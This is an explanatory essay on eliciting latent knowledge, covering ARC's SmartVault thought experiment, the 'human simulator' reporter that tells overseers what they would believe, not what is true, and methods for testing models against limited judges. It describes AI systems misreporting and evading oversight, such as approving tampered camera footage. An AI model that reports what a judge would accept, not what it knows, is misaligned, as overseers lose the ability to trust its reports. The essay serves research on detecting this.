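# Testing whether a model reports the truth or what a human judge would believe

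## The truthful reporter and the reporter that predicts the judge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including things its overseers cannot check. The knowledge is "latent" in that it shapes what the system does without showing up in what it says. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

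The difficulty comes from how developers train a system to answer questions. They show it examples with answers labeled by people, who can label only what they are able to judge. The system may learn from these examples to report what is true, or it may equally learn to report what the labeler would have said. If the labelers judged correctly, these two strategies give the same answer to every training question and differ only on questions that nobody could have labeled.

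### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, the machinery it uses to act on the room. No human can operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system does it. The core of that system is a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. The system runs the predictor on many sequences. People, or a model trained on their judgments, then judge the forecast videos, and the vault carries out a sequence whose video looks good.

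People can follow some of the sequences from start to finish, but many are far too complicated, and people can judge those only by the forecast video. The video is weak evidence, because a search for good-looking videos will also turn up sequences that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. More cameras would make such tricks harder, but ARC does not want to depend on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them at once, and partly because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is already in trouble.

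The predictor, though, must have modeled what happens in the room. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because a thief will have tampered with the camera, its computation must represent the tampering somewhere. ARC proposes adding a second output to the network, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter can use the predictor's activations, which are the values of the network's units as it processes an input. Engineers teach the reporter to answer by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job.

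For those examples, ARC imagines letting a weak AI run the vault. People can then see everything that happens, including occasional, obvious attempts at tampering. They answer the questions, and training pushes the reporter towards their answers. Developers of language models often use reward from human ratings instead. People score or compare a model's answers, and training makes answers like the well-rated ones more likely. Either way, the training signal comes from what a person believes about the case, and the argument depends only on that. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly while the weak AI is in charge will keep doing so when the strong one takes over.

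### Two ways to answer the same question

To see how the hope could fail, ARC assumes the predictor contains a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for each variable that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Given the observed values of some variables, the net yields probabilities for the others.

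The human also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor's net might have one variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". ARC grants that no real network is this tidy, but argues that a sound training method should still work if the predictor turns out to be, so a failure in this case counts against the method.

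The *direct translator* is the reporter ARC wants. It converts the probabilities the predictor has already computed into the values the human should believe for the variables in the human's net, and reads the answer off those values. The *human simulator* takes only the first part of the video, the action sequence, and the forecast of the rest of the video from the predictor. It runs the human's own inference on this evidence to fill in the net with what the human would believe, and gives the answer the human would reach.

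Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera. The screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in place, and it goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record the movement. (The trick comes from *ELK prize results*, Alignment Research Center's write-up of a contest for solutions.) The predictor receives the opening video, with the diamond on its pedestal, and a sequence of vault actions that no human can follow. It infers that a screen will stand before the lens, that the space above the pedestal will be empty, and that the diamond will be in a bag on its way to the door. Because the camera will be filming the screen, the predictor forecasts a picture of an undisturbed diamond.

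The direct translator searches the points in space, finds the diamond in the bag, sets the human's variable to "inside a robber's pack" and answers no. The human simulator doesn't use those points. It gives the human's net a video in which the diamond stays put and a list of actions that mean nothing to a human. The net puts nearly all its probability on "inside the SmartVault", so the simulator answers yes.

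The Alignment Research Center compares a case of tampering to a second case in which the video is the same but the diamond really is safe. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the direct translator answers no in the first case and yes in the second. The human simulator answers yes in both, because it predicts what a human would believe from the video, which is identical in the two cases.

ARC also wrote a version in code, which relies less on intuitions about diamonds. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. Humans see only the number of living cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they infer objects from how these totals change, such as an object of size five that travels diagonally. When asked whether such an object is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the grid histories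 that have the right pattern of cells there. The human simulator reduces each history to block totals, works out what a human would infer from them, and reports that.

### Why the training loss cannot separate them

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. Let *h*(*x*) be the label a human gives to case *x*, *t*(*x*) the direct translator's answer and *s*(*x*) the human simulator's. The human simulator computes what the human would say, so *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) in every case, easy or hard. On the easy cases, the human is right and the predictor represents what happened correctly, so *t*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) as well. Both reporters therefore have the same loss on a training set of easy cases, however many it contains.

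Which reporter training produces then depends on the procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. ARC finds it plausible at first sight that this bias favours the direct translator, because the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. The Game of Life version shows how training could produce the human simulator instead. The direct translator has to store the cell pattern for each kind of object, so it grows in step with the patterns. The human simulator stores the human's rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. With large enough patterns, the human simulator is the simpler program, and a procedure that favours simple programs will find it first.

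Training may still produce a truthful reporter, but it isn't guaranteed to. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general theorem, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that training based only on behaviour can't provide this guarantee.

The problem is harder when some labels are wrong. Suppose 200 of a million labels are wrong because a reflection on the glass fooled the labeller into missing a theft. The human simulator predicts the labeller's error and matches all 200 labels. The direct translator reports the theft and is penalised each time. Training now favours the human simulator, and collecting more labels from the same people only adds more errors of this kind.

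ARC first makes this point about any mistake, but its appendix on data errors refers to systematic ones. The difference matters when cleaning a dataset, because the mistakes that favour the human simulator are those a model could learn to predict. If a tired labeller hits the wrong key at random, the video gives no sign of it, and neither reporter can match the label except by luck. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the judge. Real networks are not optimal, and one may well ignore a handful of odd labels, though how many is an empirical question.

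As a rough guide, ARC suggests that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach honest reporting, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm, while a reporter that needs a billion examples would need a rate near one in a billion. Engineers can also soften the loss so that it penalises an answer only when a human is confident that some alternative is clearly better. A direct translator is then not penalised for disagreeing with a label the human was unsure of, but it is still penalised when the human is confident and wrong. ARC still put label errors second on its list, because even with perfect labels the two reporters would score equally well.

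The same ambiguity arises in an example from Friedl and colleagues, in which a model learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned either to judge the code or to predict what the engineer would say. These two approaches would give different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot.

### Truthful, honest, and knowing better

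"Telling the truth" runs together two properties that a tester has to keep apart. In the definitions of Friedl and colleagues, an answer is *truthful* if it matches the world. It is *honest* if it is the answerer's own best guess. In symbols, let *Y* be the thing in question and *o* what the model has observed. The answer *y* is honest when

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every alternative *ŷ*,

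with the probabilities taken from the model's own picture of the world. A predictor that gives a 90% chance to the diamond's being safe, when a thief in fact has it, supports an answer of "yes" that is honest and false. The two properties coincide for a model that is capable enough and well enough placed to guess right. Short of that they can move separately. The makers of MASK, a test with over 1,000 scenarios, complain in *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* that developers often report growing truthfulness when part of what has grown is accuracy; larger models, they found, were not necessarily more honest.

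The direct translator is an honest reporter, and it is truthful only as far as the predictor is right. An answer key, however good, measures truthfulness. When a reporter fails against the key, the predictor may simply not have known, and then there was nothing to elicit. So a tester needs some ground for saying that the model knew better. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and thinks one unlikely before someone solves the problem. It has a list of informal signs, none of them strictly necessary, which together make a strong case that a model gave one answer while knowing that another was better:

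- The question is plainly about something in the world, and the two answers are far apart. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs is a clear case. Someone who replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not.
- The thing has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
- The model has the language for it. It can predict what people would say about the matter, hypothetical cases included, and it answers correctly where people can work out the answer themselves.
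- The fact matters to the model's own task, so that the best forecast would have been different had the fact been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and the model owes its low loss to that tracking, in general and on the case at hand.

A predictor shows all of these signs if it forecasts a diamond on camera *because* a convincing fake will stand on the pedestal. If its reporter then reports that the diamond never left, ignorance probably doesn't explain the error. A tester can check for most of the signs by choosing the question well and asking the model other questions. The last two take more work, because the tester has to vary the fact and see whether the forecast changes with it, or look inside the network.

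### What sort of thing is the human simulator?

People use the name for two different reporters. One aims to score well in training. Christiano had described it earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, as a policy that predicts how a human would answer, or more broadly one that games whatever loss function the engineers choose. Such a reporter needs a model of the judge, which it may get with little extra learning. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them has had to learn how people think, and the reporter can reuse what it learned. ARC considers this reuse almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together.

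The other reporter contains nothing about the judge. It has learned to work out answers itself from the video and the actions, using concepts much like a human's, and it never uses the predictor's conclusions. It learned only this from the easy cases because this is enough to answer them. It gets the screen robbery wrong because the evidence it looks at does not contain the answer. ARC's Bayes net definition fits this reporter at least as well as the one that predicts the judge, since the definition specifies a computation and doesn't mention aims.

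Both reporters answer yes on the screen robbery, but other cases can tell them apart. Suppose the judge has a known blind spot for thefts at the very edge of the frame, which a careful viewer of the same video would catch. A reporter that predicts the judge will miss those thefts too. A reporter that reasons for itself will catch them, unless the training labels taught it the same blind spot. Or suppose the experimenters bring in a more perceptive judge and tell the model. The first reporter's answers should shift towards what the new judge would say, while the second's should stay the same. On questions that are simply too hard, the first will reproduce the judge's particular wrong answer, while the second will make its own mistakes, which may vary. It is therefore useful to record *which* wrong answer a reporter gave, not just that it was wrong.

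A judge-predictor and a self-reasoner also need different remedies. Hiding information about the judge might hamper a judge-predictor but would not affect a self-reasoner, which has to be made to use the predictor. ARC made a narrower distinction, between a reporter that uses the predictor's model of humans and one that builds its own. It concentrated on the second kind because a reporter blocked from using the predictor's model could still build one itself.

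Language models seem more likely to become the judge-predictor than the truthful reporter, because they are trained on so much human writing, but this is a guess about training. At least one line of work relies on this guess. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adopts ARC's pair of reporters and trains a language model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, so that in use it can answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This method can make a difference only if the model's answers depend on who is evaluating.

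### Why ARC argued on paper

ARC's report contains no experiments. ARC tests proposals with a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation where that training would produce a bad one. A single coherent situation, however improbable, is enough to defeat a proposal. ARC tested several schemes for better labels and several penalties on bad reporters this way, and none worked in the worst case.

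ARC insisted on the worst case because a method that works with human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. It worked on paper because one can try many training strategies that way in the time it takes to build and test one. An ambitious target also narrows the search by ruling out most candidates early. The models of 2021 were too weak to show the hardest forms of the problem, and ARC worried that people might urgently need the results soon after experiments became easy.

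Christiano did not think this ruled out experiments. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, also from 2021, he wrote that people could learn a lot by running them right away, and that he knew of nobody who planned to.

The argument from weak models is now much less convincing. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic described a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, including cases in which a model under pressure contradicts a fact it states correctly when asked neutrally. Current models are plainly strong enough to show a gap between what they know and what they report. ARC's remaining worry concerns facts that only the model knows. In Anthropic's factual cases, asking neutrally reveals what the model knows, but a human simulator facing a fooled judge would give the same false answer however neutral the question.

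## Designing a test in which the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not

Nobody can grade a model's answers about facts that only the model knows, so an experimenter has to recreate that gap in knowledge using questions with known answers. The experimenter withholds the answers from a judge who can't work them out, which puts the judge in the same position as the people watching the SmartVault's camera. Because the experimenter knows the answers, they can see what the model does when the judge is wrong.

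The test has five steps:

1. Choose a field with known answers.
2. Show that the model has the knowledge, for instance by training a copy of it on true answers and seeing how well the copy does.
3. Limit the judge. Pick someone without the expertise, cut the time, or hide part of the evidence. Then record the judge's own answer to every test question.
4. Train the model only on questions the judge can check, with the judge's answers as labels.
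5. Score the model on *disagreement questions*, where the true answer differs from the one the judge would give.

The first three steps take most of the effort, and a mistake in any of them can let a human simulator pass the test or make a direct translator fail it.

### Christiano's translation experiment

Christiano described such a test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. He imagined a language model such as GPT-3 that has learned to predict English and French text without a large set of translations. Someone who knows no French wants to ask it, in English, what a French word means in a particular sentence or how the speaker seems to feel. The model should have learned a good deal about this, because meaning and mood both help to predict the next word.

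Christiano splits the knowledge into three categories. The judge can look up grammar in a textbook and the meanings of words in a dictionary, but can't assess tone beyond the literal meaning. Training then covers five cells of a grid:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | trained | trained | trained |
| Model answers questions about it accurately | trained | trained | **?** |

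The experimenter wants to know whether the model can do the task in the sixth cell without being trained on it. The top row makes this a test of honesty because it shows that the model already uses tone to predict sentences. Many models fail in a new domain because they don't understand it, but if this one answers questions about tone badly, the fault is probably in its reporting.

Bilingual speakers, who know the correct answers, grade the model's answers. During training they grade only grammar and definitions, and afterwards they grade tone. Christiano suggests comparing two models on the same category, such as grammar, when only one of them was trained on it. Comparing one model's tone score with its grammar score would be misleading, because tone may be harder. He also wanted people to read the wrong answers to see what kinds of mistakes they were.

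With different columns, an experimenter could train on questions about German and Spanish and test on French, train on sentences at school reading levels and test at college level, or train on fiction and news and test on informal dialogue. Christiano doubted that grammar, definitions and tone made the best split, and was unsure what would. He thought that if different splits gave different results, it would be worth finding out why.

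Christiano chose only three to five columns because he thought the real problem has few too, although machine learning usually generalises better from a thousand varied categories. People answer some questions quickly and others after careful thought. On harder questions, even careful people make mistakes that a really thorough analysis would catch, and some questions they never get right. Training can reach all but the last kind, so a model has to make the jump to that kind with only two or three earlier jumps to learn from. Success with a thousand similar columns would be weak evidence that it could do so.

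Christiano's biggest worry about using a language model was that it had already read many honest explanations of French sentences and hardly any convincing nonsense about them. The model might therefore report honestly about French for a reason that would not apply to subjects no human understands. His alternative was a model trained both to play the board game Go and to answer questions in English. The experimenter would fine-tune it on some kinds of question about its games, such as whether a group of stones is alive or dead, and hold out another kind, such as what threats it has in a fight. A model that plays the video game StarCraft and has never read anything about it would make an even cleaner test.

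Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result on translation at roughly 50%. If the result was negative, he expected the cause to be some more ordinary failure, because he thought predicting the judge was beyond systems like GPT-3. So a low score on the held-out column is on its own only weak evidence of a human simulator, and the experimenter also has to look at how the model went wrong.

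### Training for plausible answers

Christiano guessed that training on two categories and hoping the results would carry over to the third would fail. He was more hopeful about a variant that adds a row to the grid for plausible answers, which the judge can train in all three columns. For example, a model asked whether an author is angry or sad might reply that "en colère" means "angry". A judge who knows no French can tell that this is the wrong kind of reply. A reply that points to a particular word and explains why it suggests sadness is the right kind, even if the judge can't check it. The judge can also compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning, or ask about the same construction in several sentences and check whether the answers are consistent.

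One objection to plausibility training is that it trains a model to look right. If honesty has not carried over to questions about tone, the training will leave many false answers in place and make them harder to spot. The checks also don't single out honesty. A completely honest reporter passes them, but a coherent reporter that is often wrong may pass too, as may any reporter in between.

Christiano argues that a model can answer questions badly in a great many ways, and each added check rules some out. After enough checks, the only reporters left are those whose answers hold up however a person investigates them. Giving such answers takes work, because the reporter has to understand what people mean by the terms and how the facts constrain one another. Telling the truth might then be the easiest way left to pass. The checks also teach the model what a question about tone means, which it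 may not have known. Christiano admitted that it was too optimistic to expect only a few isolated reporters to survive.

I find it hard to settle this by argument, and an experimenter with a key doesn't have to.

The experimenter can train one copy of the model with the plausibility checks and one without, then mark both against the true tone. If adding the checks raises the judge's approval from 50% to 90% but accuracy only from 50% to 55% (invented figures), the checks have mostly hidden the failure. If accuracy rises along with approval, Christiano's hope has some support.

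### Sandwiching

Such tests are based on *sandwiching*, which *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed as a way to practise supervising models that know more than their supervisors. The experimenter finds a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The more capable group trains the model first, which shows what it can do. The experimenter then looks for a way for the less capable group to get the same performance. Cotra's examples include a coding model supervised by people who can't code, a model answering economics or physics questions for people who know very little about either subject, and a translation model supervised by people who speak only one of the two languages.

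*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, without the experts' help, until they are convinced that they have succeeded. The experts then check whether they have. The outer loop repeats this with improved methods, in the hope of finding one that works on the first attempt with no expert to check it. Bowman and colleagues call such a model misaligned if it performs badly when simply asked but is *capable*, meaning that a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate number of good examples, gets it to perform well.

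In their own experiment, some judges answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU set, in subjects most of them didn't know. Others answered questions from the QuALITY set about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each judge answered 100 questions with access to a chat assistant, which was often wrong, and a separate 100 without it.

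| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals alone | 57% | 49% |
| Individuals' votes combined, no model | 66% | 50% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Individuals with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Votes combined, with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

In each group of five, one participant working alone beat the model and did far better than the other four, scoring 84% on the exam questions in one group and 89% on the stories in the other. These two were apparently very good at trivia and speed-reading. Bowman and colleagues left them out because a judge who knows more than the model breaks the design, though they note that this makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help. Combining votes also raised accuracy on the exam questions, where four people together, without the model, did as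 well as the model. An experimenter therefore has to measure the accuracy of whatever will supply the labels, whether that is one person or a vote.

The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after every question so they could learn which strategies worked. This seems to have taught them little about the material, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. In a test of honesty, though, the judge should not see the correct answers, because a judge who learns from them no longer has the limited knowledge the test requires.

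Most work in this line tries to help the judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the sandwich design to bring non-experts' supervision closer to experts' in *vibe coding*, where people describe the software they want and a model builds it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a debate lets a weaker judge label a stronger model's answers better than the judge could from the answers alone. This help reduces the number of disagreement questions, but some will usually remain, and it doesn't show what the model does on them. Bowman's assisted participants were right on 81% of the 84 exam questions where they were collectively most confident, so they were confidently wrong on about 16. A human simulator trained on their answers would learn to give the same wrong answers.

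### Dividing training questions from test questions

"Train only on what the judge can check" can describe two experiments. In Christiano's experiment, all the training labels are correct and the hard questions appear only in the test, so the result depends on the inductive bias of training. In the other, the judge also labels hard questions for the training set and gets some of them wrong. If these mistakes are predictable, they favour the human simulator. *Weak-to-strong training*, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, is an experiment of this second kind.

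Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) mainly used wrong labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and wrote that they did not know whether experiments with or without wrong labels were more relevant to future systems. A tester should at least report which kind of experiment produced a result, because a model that learns to be a direct translator despite wrong labels has passed a harder test than one trained only on correct labels.

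For the version with correct labels, the experimenter needs a way to tell easy questions from hard ones. Some data, such as chess puzzles, come with difficulty ratings. For data without them, Burns and colleagues rated each question by the smallest model that could reliably answer it after training on true labels. They also had GPT-4 pick the easier question in each pair. GPT-4's ratings agreed fairly well with people's on mathematics problems, but less well on some language tasks. There it tended to rate long questions as hard, even though the extra context may have made them easier. If the judge is a person, giving them the questions is a safer and more direct way to measure difficulty.

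### Which questions carry evidence

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has become a direct translator or a human simulator. By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds between them by a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(answer | direct translator) / Pr(answer | human simulator)

When the judge is right, a model that reports the truth and one that reports what the judge would believe give the same answer with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the ratios from a thousand such questions still gives 1. A perfect score on these questions shows that the model is competent but doesn't change the odds between the two kinds of model.

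On a single disagreement question, a direct translator might answer truthfully with probability 0.9, since its predictor is sometimes wrong, and a human simulator with probability 0.05. A truthful answer is then 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely from the translator as from the simulator, so a tester who began with even odds should now favour the translator by 18 to 1, or about 95%. A second truthful answer raises the odds to 324 to 1 if the two questions are independent, but they may not be. If the judge gets all the questions wrong because of the same missing fact, a hundred questions may provide little more evidence than one.

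The ratio also compares only the two reporters the tester specified. A model may instead answer truthfully about tone and predict the judge about everything else, or work out answers without using the predictor. The ratio will still favor whichever of the two reporters fits better, even if both fit poorly.

Errors in the answer key do more harm here than in an ordinary exam. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 1,000 questions, and the judge answers those 10 correctly but gets 50 others wrong. The key and the judge then disagree on 60 questions, and the key is wrong on one in six of them. A truthful model would lose marks on all 10. Experts should therefore recheck every question on which the key and the judge disagree before anyone scores a model on it, even if the key seems accurate overall.

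The number of questions limits how low a failure rate the test can establish, even if the model passes every one. A model that fails each of 300 independent disagreement questions with probability *p* passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.01. Passing all 300 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Showing that it is at most one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions without a failure. Both bounds apply only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions, and may not hold for real cases.

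### AUROC and the performance gap recovered

Many tests ask a model, or a detector attached to it, to give each statement a score for how likely it is to be true. The usual measure of such scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Let *s*⁺ be the score of a randomly chosen true statement and *s*⁻ that of a randomly chosen false one. Then

AUROC = Pr(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ Pr(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻).

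The measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", and it doesn't depend on how many of the statements are true.

A high overall AUROC can still hide a human simulator. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 statements, half of them true, suppose the judge assesses 90% of each half correctly. A simulator that gives 1 to every statement the judge believes and 0 to the rest has an overall AUROC of 0.9. On the 100 statements the judge gets wrong, it gives every true statement 0 and every false one 1, so its AUROC is 0. A tester should report results on those statements separately.

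A detector may also track something other than truth or the judge's opinion. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built test sets in which another conspicuous feature competes with the one they wanted to detect. On a set of political claims, most of the methods they tried detected political leaning when the prompt asked for truth. Those methods would have seemed accurate on a test set where the true claims came mostly from one side.

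AUROC also measures only the order of the scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no correct answer and should get middling scores. Many methods were at least as confident about the value judgments as about the mathematics. AUROC on the mathematics would not have revealed this, so the researchers also measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics.

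The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) puts a trained model between two reference points. Burns and colleagues introduced it for weak-to-strong training, and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept it:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here *weak* is the judge's accuracy, *student* is the accuracy of the model trained on the judge's labels, and *ceiling* is the accuracy of the same model trained on true labels. The score is 0 if the student only matches the judge's accuracy and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

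In an image experiment, Burns and colleagues labeled photographs with AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on DINO, a stronger vision model. The probe reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, so the PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), about 0.42. A smaller version of DINO reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but it reached only 63.7% with true labels, so its PGR was higher, at about 0.58. A more accurate model can have a lower PGR because PGR is measured relative to each model's own ceiling, its accuracy with true labels.

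A perfect human simulator has a PGR of 0 because it is right as often as the judge. But a PGR of 0 doesn't prove that a student is simulating the judge, because a student that makes the same number of different mistakes also scores 0. PGR is unstable when the ceiling is only slightly above the judge. If the gap is two percentage points, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.5. On disagreement questions alone, the judge's accuracy is 0 by construction, so PGR is the student's accuracy divided by the ceiling's.

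The answer key can leak into these numbers even if no true label is used in training. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. They call this cheating because it requires the key. Trying several methods and keeping the one with the best true score is similar. As a precaution, Burns and colleagues held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks while they developed their methods.

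### Matching the model's errors to the judge's

With several wrong options to choose from, a tester can compare the model's errors with the judge's.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 disagreement questions and gets 30 wrong. Each question has one correct option and three wrong ones, one of which is the judge's answer. If the model's errors fell at random among the three wrong options, about 10 would match the judge's answers, but 27 do. The chance of random errors producing 27 or more matches is well below one in a billion.

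So the errors aren't random, but that doesn't mean the model learned them from the judge. Some wrong options are more tempting than others. A judge may confuse two drugs because their names are alike, and a model could make the same mistake for the same reason without any information about the judge.

To tell these apart, the tester needs to give the same 100 questions to a control, a copy of the model that was never trained on the judge's labels. If the control gets 28 wrong and 25 of those match the judge's errors, then the judge's errors are mostly ones the model tends to make without that training, and training has added very little. If the control gets only 12 wrong, of which 5 match, then training on the judge's labels has caused 22 more of the judge's errors, and the tester can look up the questions that the control got right and the trained model got wrong.

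If the judge's training labels were all correct, a copy trained on true answers to the same easy questions can't serve as a control, because its training would have been identical. The tester can instead use the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, or a copy trained on true answers to other hard questions. The tester can also train two copies on labels from two judges who are equally accurate but make different mistakes. If each copy's errors match those of its own judge, they can't be explained by the wrong answers being tempting in themselves.

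The model gave 70 truthful answers, and a likelihood ratio would overwhelmingly favour the direct translator. But a translator that is truthful nine times in ten should make about 10 errors on 100 questions, and this model made 30, so neither reporter fits the results. More likely, the model answers truthfully on some kinds of question and predicts the judge on others. The search for what separates those kinds of question should start with the 27 matching errors.

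Questions with only two options don't allow this comparison between wrong answers, because when the judge is wrong, the only wrong option is the judge's answer. The tester can still measure how often the model agrees with the judge. A model that was always truthful would agree as often as the judge was right. Burns and colleagues, who turned all their language tasks into two-option questions, found that models trained in the simplest way often agreed with their judges more often than the judges were right, so the models must have shared some of the judges' errors. With two options, only the control can show where those errors came from.

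### Faults in the design

If the model lacks the knowledge, the copy trained on true answers will do badly, often with errors scattered over all the wrong options. If that copy does well, many thousands of true labels may have taught it the subject, so the experimenter should check how few examples it needs. A model that does well after a handful probably had the knowledge already. The wording of a question can also expose a smaller gap in knowledge. For example, a model may understand the mood of French sentences but not know what its questioner means by "tone".

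A model may also pass because its pretraining text included what well-informed people wrote about the subject. A reporter that merely predicts what an *expert* would say will then answer the disagreement questions correctly, but it is still a human simulator and would fail on questions no expert can answer. Correct answers to a simple prompt, before any training on the judge's labels, are a sign of this problem. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models had been trained on science questions like those in one of their test sets. Such a reporter's accuracy should fall if the experimenter switches to facts that nobody had written down when the model was trained, such as the details of a newly generated game. The experiment with AlexNet and DINO partly checked for this problem, since DINO was trained without image labels.

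The third fault is a judge whose errors are random, which leaves a human simulator nothing to copy. Burns and colleagues showed how much this matters with a set of science questions. In one version, the judge was a probe that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy it perfectly. The student did hardly any better than the judge. In another, they flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the judge's. The student did much better than these labels, because random errors tend to cancel out. When they added random errors to the copyable judge's labels, the student learned to ignore the added errors and ended up close to the judge's own accuracy, so it had recovered the judge's original answers, as a human simulator would.

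The researchers then made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that gave the judge's opinion and asked what the model thought. This even simpler change cut the average PGR from around 0.2 to 0.002. A judge who talks to the model during the test can also reveal an opinion by accident, and the model may repeat it. Bowman's participants found that their assistant sometimes went along with their misunderstandings.

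If a student easily beats its judge and shares the judge's errors no more often than the control does, the experimenter should therefore be suspicious of the judge. The experimenter can check by training a separate model to predict the judge's answers on new questions, including the wrong ones. If that model can't predict the judge's errors, the test was too easy. Small models may be poor judges because a large model has had little chance to learn how they err, whereas it has read a vast amount of human writing, including the mistakes. Human judges are slower and cost more, but their errors are the ones that matter. Some experimenters instead train a model to make a systematic error whenever a cue appears, which ensures that its errors follow a pattern.

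## What happens when models are trained on checkable questions and scored on uncheckable ones

The simplest experiments look only at a model's answers. Researchers train the model on labels or ratings that a limited judge can supply, then score it on questions where the judge is wrong or has no opinion. Models are often more accurate than their judges, but several of the best-known studies don't separately measure whether the models' remaining errors are the same as the judge's.

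### A large model taught by a small one

Burns and colleagues used small models as stand-in judges. They fine-tuned each judge on true labels, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a larger student on those labels. All the judges and students came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The test questions were also new but no harder than those the judge had labelled, so the "uncheckable" questions here are the ones the judge got wrong.

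With plain fine-tuning on the judge's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% even with very weak judges, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest judges, over 40% in some cases where judge and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

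On chess, PGR fell as the student model got larger. Training on labels from very weak judges left some students solving fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show this kind of loss because its baseline is the judge's accuracy, not the student's accuracy before fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and the judge gave the same answer, and did so separately for questions the judge got right and questions the judge got wrong. On two-option questions these measurements fit together simply. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy, *r* the share of the judge's right answers that the student repeats, and *w* the share of the judge's wrong answers that it repeats. Then

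accuracy = *a r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

agreement = *a r* + (1 − *a*) *w*

accuracy − agreement = (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*w*)

A student therefore matches the truth more often than it matches the judge if and only if it repeats fewer than half of the judge's errors. For example, if a judge is right 70% of the time, a student that repeats 95% of the judge's right answers and 70% of the wrong ones is 75.5% accurate and agrees with the judge 87.5% of the time. If the student repeats only 30% of the wrong answers, it is 87.5% accurate and agrees with the judge 75.5% of the time.

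After plain fine-tuning, students repeated some of their judges' errors on all three tasks. Larger students repeated fewer than smaller ones, which is odd because a larger model has more capacity to learn whatever it is trained on. Burns and colleagues suspect that the mistakes of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit.

### Letting the student overrule the judge

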